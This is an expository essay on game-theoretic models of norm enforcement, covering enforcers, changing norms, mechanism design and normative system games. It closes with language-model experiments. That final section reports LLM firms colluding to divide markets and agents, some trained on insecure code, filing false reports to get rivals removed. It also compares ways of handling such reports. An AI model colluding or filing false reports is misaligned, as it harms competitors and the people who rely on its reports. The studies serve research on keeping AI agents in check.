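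Mutual control is also difficult to express in a finite game tree, because somebody always moves last. If j can punish k and k can then punish j, nobody moves after k, so k's loyalty depends on payoffs the designer has set directly. Boella and van der Torre used the strategic form, which does not show who moves last. A designer who wanted every enforcer to face the threat of punishment would need a game that continues indefinitely, or at least one whose end the enforcers cannot foresee.

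### Changing the norms

The last method that Grossi and colleagues describe is to change the norms and keep the existing enforcer. The arm's norm determines when the label viol(i) applies, and the enforcement norms determine what j must do then. A designer can therefore widen the label to change what j has to punish without rewriting j's norms.

In their example, the designer wants to punish the arm no matter what it does. One way would be to go back to the original game, replace both enforcement norms with a norm against ever rewarding the arm, and implement that norm from the beginning. A quicker way is to add a norm that makes the permitted move a violation too:

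pre′ → [+]viol(i)

Here pre′ means that b is on a, that b and c both have nothing on them, and that it is the arm's turn. The existing enforcement norms now require j to punish the arm after either move. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre describe the enforcement mechanism as imported "for free", but this is only true if j's payoffs follow the new labels. In the earlier game, j got 1 for rewarding the arm after the permitted move. If that payoff stayed in place, j would keep rewarding the arm for that move and break the revised norm. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre do give j different payoffs in their diagram of the new game, and they mention the change. Similarly, a library can change a rule without changing its staff's contracts if it pays them for applying whatever rules are in force, but not if it pays them for each overdue fine.

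The example also removes the arm's incentive to comply. Both of its moves are now violations, and both give it a payoff of 0 if the enforcer is loyal, so it has no compliant option and no reason to prefer either move. The designer gets the punishment it wanted, but this doesn't make the arm follow a norm. Widening a label can make an agent comply only if it leaves the agent a way to avoid punishment. For example, a library that already fines people for overdue books could rule that a book returned with pages missing counts as overdue. Its librarians would then have to charge the overdue fine for these books too, but borrowers could still avoid it by returning their books intact and on time.

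## How the framework compares with mechanism design for artificial agents

Each method in the chapter changes a game so that self-interested agents do what the designer wants. Mechanism design and implementation theory, from which Grossi and colleagues take the word "implementation", have the same aim. But in those fields the designer usually has to work without knowing the players' preferences, whereas the chapter's designer can see the payoffs in the game tree.

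### What the designer knows and controls

Suppose a library wants to sell a rare book to whichever of two readers values it more. The book is worth 8 to one reader and 5 to the other, but the library doesn't know this, and if it asked them, both could exaggerate. A second-price auction avoids the problem. The readers submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the book but pays the other reader's bid. If both bid what the book is worth to them, the first reader wins and pays 5. Bidding more would not change that price, and bidding less than 5 would lose the book. The other reader could win only by bidding more than 8, and would then pay 8 for something worth 5. Honest bidding is each reader's best strategy whatever the other bids, so the same rules work for any pair of values.

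A fine for the robot arm is less robust because it deters the arm only if it exceeds what the arm gains by violating its norm. The arm gains 1, so a fine of 2 is enough, but if it gained 3, it would pay the fine and still be better off than if it had complied. The designer could cover a range of possible gains with a fine larger than all of them, and large fines have no drawback in the model. But no fine could replace the auction, because who should get the book depends on how much each reader wants it. Implementation theorists describe such aims with a social choice function, which gives the desired outcome for each possible set of preferences. In the chapter, a norm labels the same outcomes as violations whatever the agents prefer.

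The chapter's designer also has more control over payoffs than a mechanism designer does. In mechanism design, the players' preferences are fixed, and the designer decides only what follows from each combination of moves, including who pays whom. Perfect enforcement overwrites the payoffs themselves, and rewards need no budget. This makes the problem easy, because the designer can give each agent 1 if it has kept its norms by the end of the game and 0 if it has broken one. Any agent that always has a compliant move available will then comply, whatever it wanted before. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre assign their enforcer's payoffs in exactly this way. A library, by contrast, can charge a borrower for keeping a book but cannot remove what the borrower gains from having it.

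The chapter therefore leaves out the constraints that make implementation theory difficult. Grossi and colleagues suggest using concepts and techniques from mechanism design to deal with enforcers, but do not do so themselves.

### Norms as rules and norms as equilibria

Regimentation depends less on knowing the payoffs, since the arm cannot make a deleted move however much it would gain. Some game theorists think of all norms in this way. The economist Leonid Hurwicz treated institutions as the rules of a game, which fix the available moves and their results regardless of what the players prefer. Others, including the philosopher David Lewis, have treated norms as equilibria. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because other drivers do. A driver can break this norm, but anyone who switches sides alone will be worse off.

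Treating norms as the rules of the game leaves out enforcement, because players obey those rules by definition. Treating norms as equilibria explains why people comply, but not why they settled on one equilibrium when another, such as driving on the right, would have worked as well.

In Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre's framework, regimentation writes the norm into the rules of the game by removing the forbidden move. Perfect enforcement and enforcers leave that move available and are meant to make compliance an equilibrium. The norm itself is a label on outcomes, so it remains in place even if every agent ignores it.

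### Agents who choose whether to comply

Computer scientists have used games to study norms since the 1990s. In 1992, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are constraints that a designer imposes on agents so that they can work together, such as a rule that all warehouse robots keep to the right. They studied what a society gains when its members follow such a law, but Grossi and colleagues point out that they did not discuss how to get agents to follow it.

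Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, let the agents decide whether to comply with a norm. In their example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time, and the holder can keep it or hand it over. Each agent has a list of goals numbered from 0 to 8, and its utility is the number of the highest goal that is guaranteed. Goal 4 is that getting the resource always remains possible, and goal 6 is that the agent keeps getting it back. Without a norm, both agents have a utility of 4.

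The proposed norm forbids either agent to keep the resource for two turns running. If both comply, they alternate, and each reaches goal 6. If only one complies, the other always gets the resource back and may then hold on to it for good, which is goal 7. The payoffs are the changes from the original utility of 4, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
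| **Agent 1 defects** | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both agents are better off if everyone complies than if nobody does, but each would gain by defecting alone. Ågotnes and colleagues call a normative system a Nash implementation if universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium, and they chose the name to match its use in implementation theory. This norm is therefore not a Nash implementation. The other three outcomes are all equilibria, and at least one agent defects in each.

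A designer with this problem would look for a different norm, since the model has no sanctions. Grossi and colleagues would instead keep the norm and change the payoffs. If the numbers in the table were amounts that a fine could reduce, a fine of 2 for defecting would make complying better whatever the other agent did, since defecting would give 1 instead of 3 against a complier and −2 against a defector. The numbers only rank each agent's outcomes, but Ågotnes and colleagues also describe a version with utilities on a common scale.

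They proved that deciding whether any Nash implementation exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. A computer can check a proposed norm quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking is quick because each agent can only comply or defect, and the computer only has to test whether any agent would gain by defecting while the others comply. The test ignores other equilibria, so a norm can pass even if the agents might just as easily settle on breaking it.

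### Norms that must work for several sets of preferences

Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, brought back the designer's uncertainty about the agents' preferences. Their designer has a list of preference profiles, each giving the preferences of all the agents, and the norms have to work for every profile. A function f gives the desired behaviour for each profile, as a social choice function would.

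The designer tries to produce this behaviour with two types of rule. Counts-as rules define violations, such as parking a car without paying. Sanction rules attach consequences, such as a 50-euro fine, to violations. To update the game, the designer applies these rules to every state, changes the facts wherever a sanction applies, and recalculates which moves are possible. The agents' preferences stay fixed, so a sanction affects an agent's payoff only by changing which moves are possible or by changing facts the agent cares about.

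A set of norms and sanctions implements f if, for every profile on the list, every equilibrium of the updated game has the desired behaviour. This is stricter than requiring compliance in at least one equilibrium. The chapter's game between the arm and a paid enforcer would pass this test under subgame-perfect equilibrium but not under Nash equilibrium, since the arm violates the norm in one of the Nash equilibria. Bulling and Dastani allow for different equilibrium concepts, although their complexity results are for Nash equilibrium. A weakness of their definition is that a norm set also passes if it leaves the game with no equilibrium.

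### The heads-or-tails example

In Bulling and Dastani's example, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Two heads leave no mark, two tails leave a mark called m1, and a mismatch leaves both m1 and a second mark, m2. The game then returns to the start and repeats forever, with each player showing the same side every time. The designer wants m1 and m2 never to occur together, and there are two preference profiles:

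- In profile A, player 1 wants both marks to occur together at some point, and player 2 wants m2 to occur at some point. Both therefore want a mismatch.
- In profile B, player 1 wants m1 never to occur, so two heads are best. Player 2 wants some mark to occur but never both together, so two tails are best.

Players get 1 if they get what they want and 0 otherwise. Without norms, both mismatches are equilibria in profile A. Profile B also has a bad equilibrium, in which player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails. Both get 0, but neither can do better by switching alone, since each switch produces the other player's favourite result.

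The designer adds a rule that a state with both marks counts as a violation, and a sanction that removes m1 from that state. The old state with both marks then no longer exists. In the updated game, players can make a combination of moves only if its listed result is one of the remaining states. The listed result of a mismatch is the state with both marks, so a mismatch becomes impossible, and players whose strategies would require one get −1.

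| Player 1, player 2 | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| heads, tails | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| tails, heads | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| tails, tails | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

After the update, two heads and two tails are the only equilibria in both profiles, so the norm set implements f. Bulling and Dastani print different payoffs for profile B after the update, with (1, 1) for two heads and (0, 0) for mismatches. These payoffs do not follow from their definitions, but they give the same equilibria.

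The sanction in this example works by regimentation, removing the moves that lead to a violation, although it was meant to repair the violation afterwards. The paper's parking fine would become a ban in the same way if the only listed effect of parking were that the car is parked. The state with a parked car, no payment and no fine would have disappeared, so a driver with no earlier fine could not park without paying.

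The example therefore doesn't show that sanctions can motivate agents with different preferences, because no state in the updated game has both marks and the designer would succeed whatever the players wanted. Bulling and Dastani recognise that their norm sets are very powerful, since these can change any fact the agents care about. They suggest limiting which facts a norm set may change. The designer would then be more like a library, which can impose fines but cannot alter its borrowers' circumstances at will.

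### The difficulty of finding norms, and their cost

Bulling and Dastani proved that checking whether a given norm set implements f is Π₂ᴾ-complete. The symbol describes the question's logical form, which has two layers. For every combination of strategies, either the behaviour is as desired or there exists a player who would gain by deviating. Deciding whether any norm set implements f adds a third layer, an initial "there exists", and is Σ₃ᴾ-complete. NP problems have only one layer, a "there exists". These are worst-case results, and particular systems may be much easier.

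The chapter's problem is far easier. Backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a single pass through the game tree. A designer who can overwrite the payoffs also doesn't have to search for suitable ones, because rewarding each agent for its own compliance is enough.

Bulling and Dastani (2016) extended the work in a long journal article, *Norm-based mechanism design*, and added a language for writing programs with norms and sanctions. Perelli (2019) later introduced costs in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, which considers norms that restrict what agents can do. A designer can use these norms to create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour, or to rule out equilibria without it. Perelli proved that suitable norms exist for every admissible case, so the remaining question is how much they cost. The designer may pay once for introducing a restriction or again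 each time it applies. A similar question would arise in the chapter if rewards and punishments had a price.

### Reception and experiments with language models

The chapter has attracted little attention. A university research portal lists seven Scopus citations for it, and another lists twelve for Bulling and Dastani's *Norm-based mechanism design*, though Scopus does not cover all research.

The similarity between the two projects does not show that one led to the other. Bulling and Dastani cite Grossi's doctoral thesis and his paper with Dastani on normative programs, but not the 2010 chapter. The same is true of their short 2011 paper, *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design*.

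Recent experiments test similar ideas on agents that run on language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into normative systems, citing Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws, work by Boella and colleagues, and the AMELI platform. In its experiments, pairs of language models ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can collude by dividing up the market, with each specialising in different goods.

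Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions across six pairings of models, with 90 runs per condition. One group of firms had no special rules, and another had a written prohibition on collusion in its instructions. For the third group, one program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, and another applied penalties from a public set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with penalties. The written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement. Firms given only the prohibition behaved much like the robot arm, which ignores a violation label that does not affect its payoff. The researchers attribute the drop to incentives together with public information about the rules, but their comparison does not separate the two.

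Imposing penalties can also use up the enforcer's own resources, though it does not in the chapter. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models spend tokens on punishing or rewarding each other in a game about contributing to a common pool. A punishment token took three tokens from its target, and a reward token added one. Since agents give up their own tokens to sanction others, each may prefer to leave sanctioning to the rest.

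Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied enforcers who gain from punishing the innocent. Their agents competed in three simulations: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent removed from the system earned nothing more. The paper cites research on mechanism design but not the work on normative multi-agent systems.

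Half the agents in each simulation were bad. The researchers either told them to win at all costs, with or without hints about abusing the reporting system, or trained them on unrelated bad material such as insecure code. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained this way filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. When every report led to removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

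Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. They scored each method on how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones, with 1 meaning no better than chance:

| What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The accused agent is out | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
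| As above, but a false report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reports count for less if the reporter has been wrong before | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| As above, but each further false report costs more reputation | 1.77 | 4.47 |

In the last method, an agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. After v valid and f false reports, its reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how heavily false reports count. If k is 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. Without the rising penalty, an agent could mix true and false reports and keep a stable reputation.

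Removing false reporters worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents who had made honest mistakes. Rising penalties had a lower best score than three of the other methods, but they came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases and had the highest worst score of any method. Ye and Steinhardt recommend them to designers who do not know what kind of bad agent to expect. Mechanism designers face the same problem when they choose rules before knowing the players' preferences, although the evidence here comes from simulations of particular models and not from a proof that covers every possible agent.
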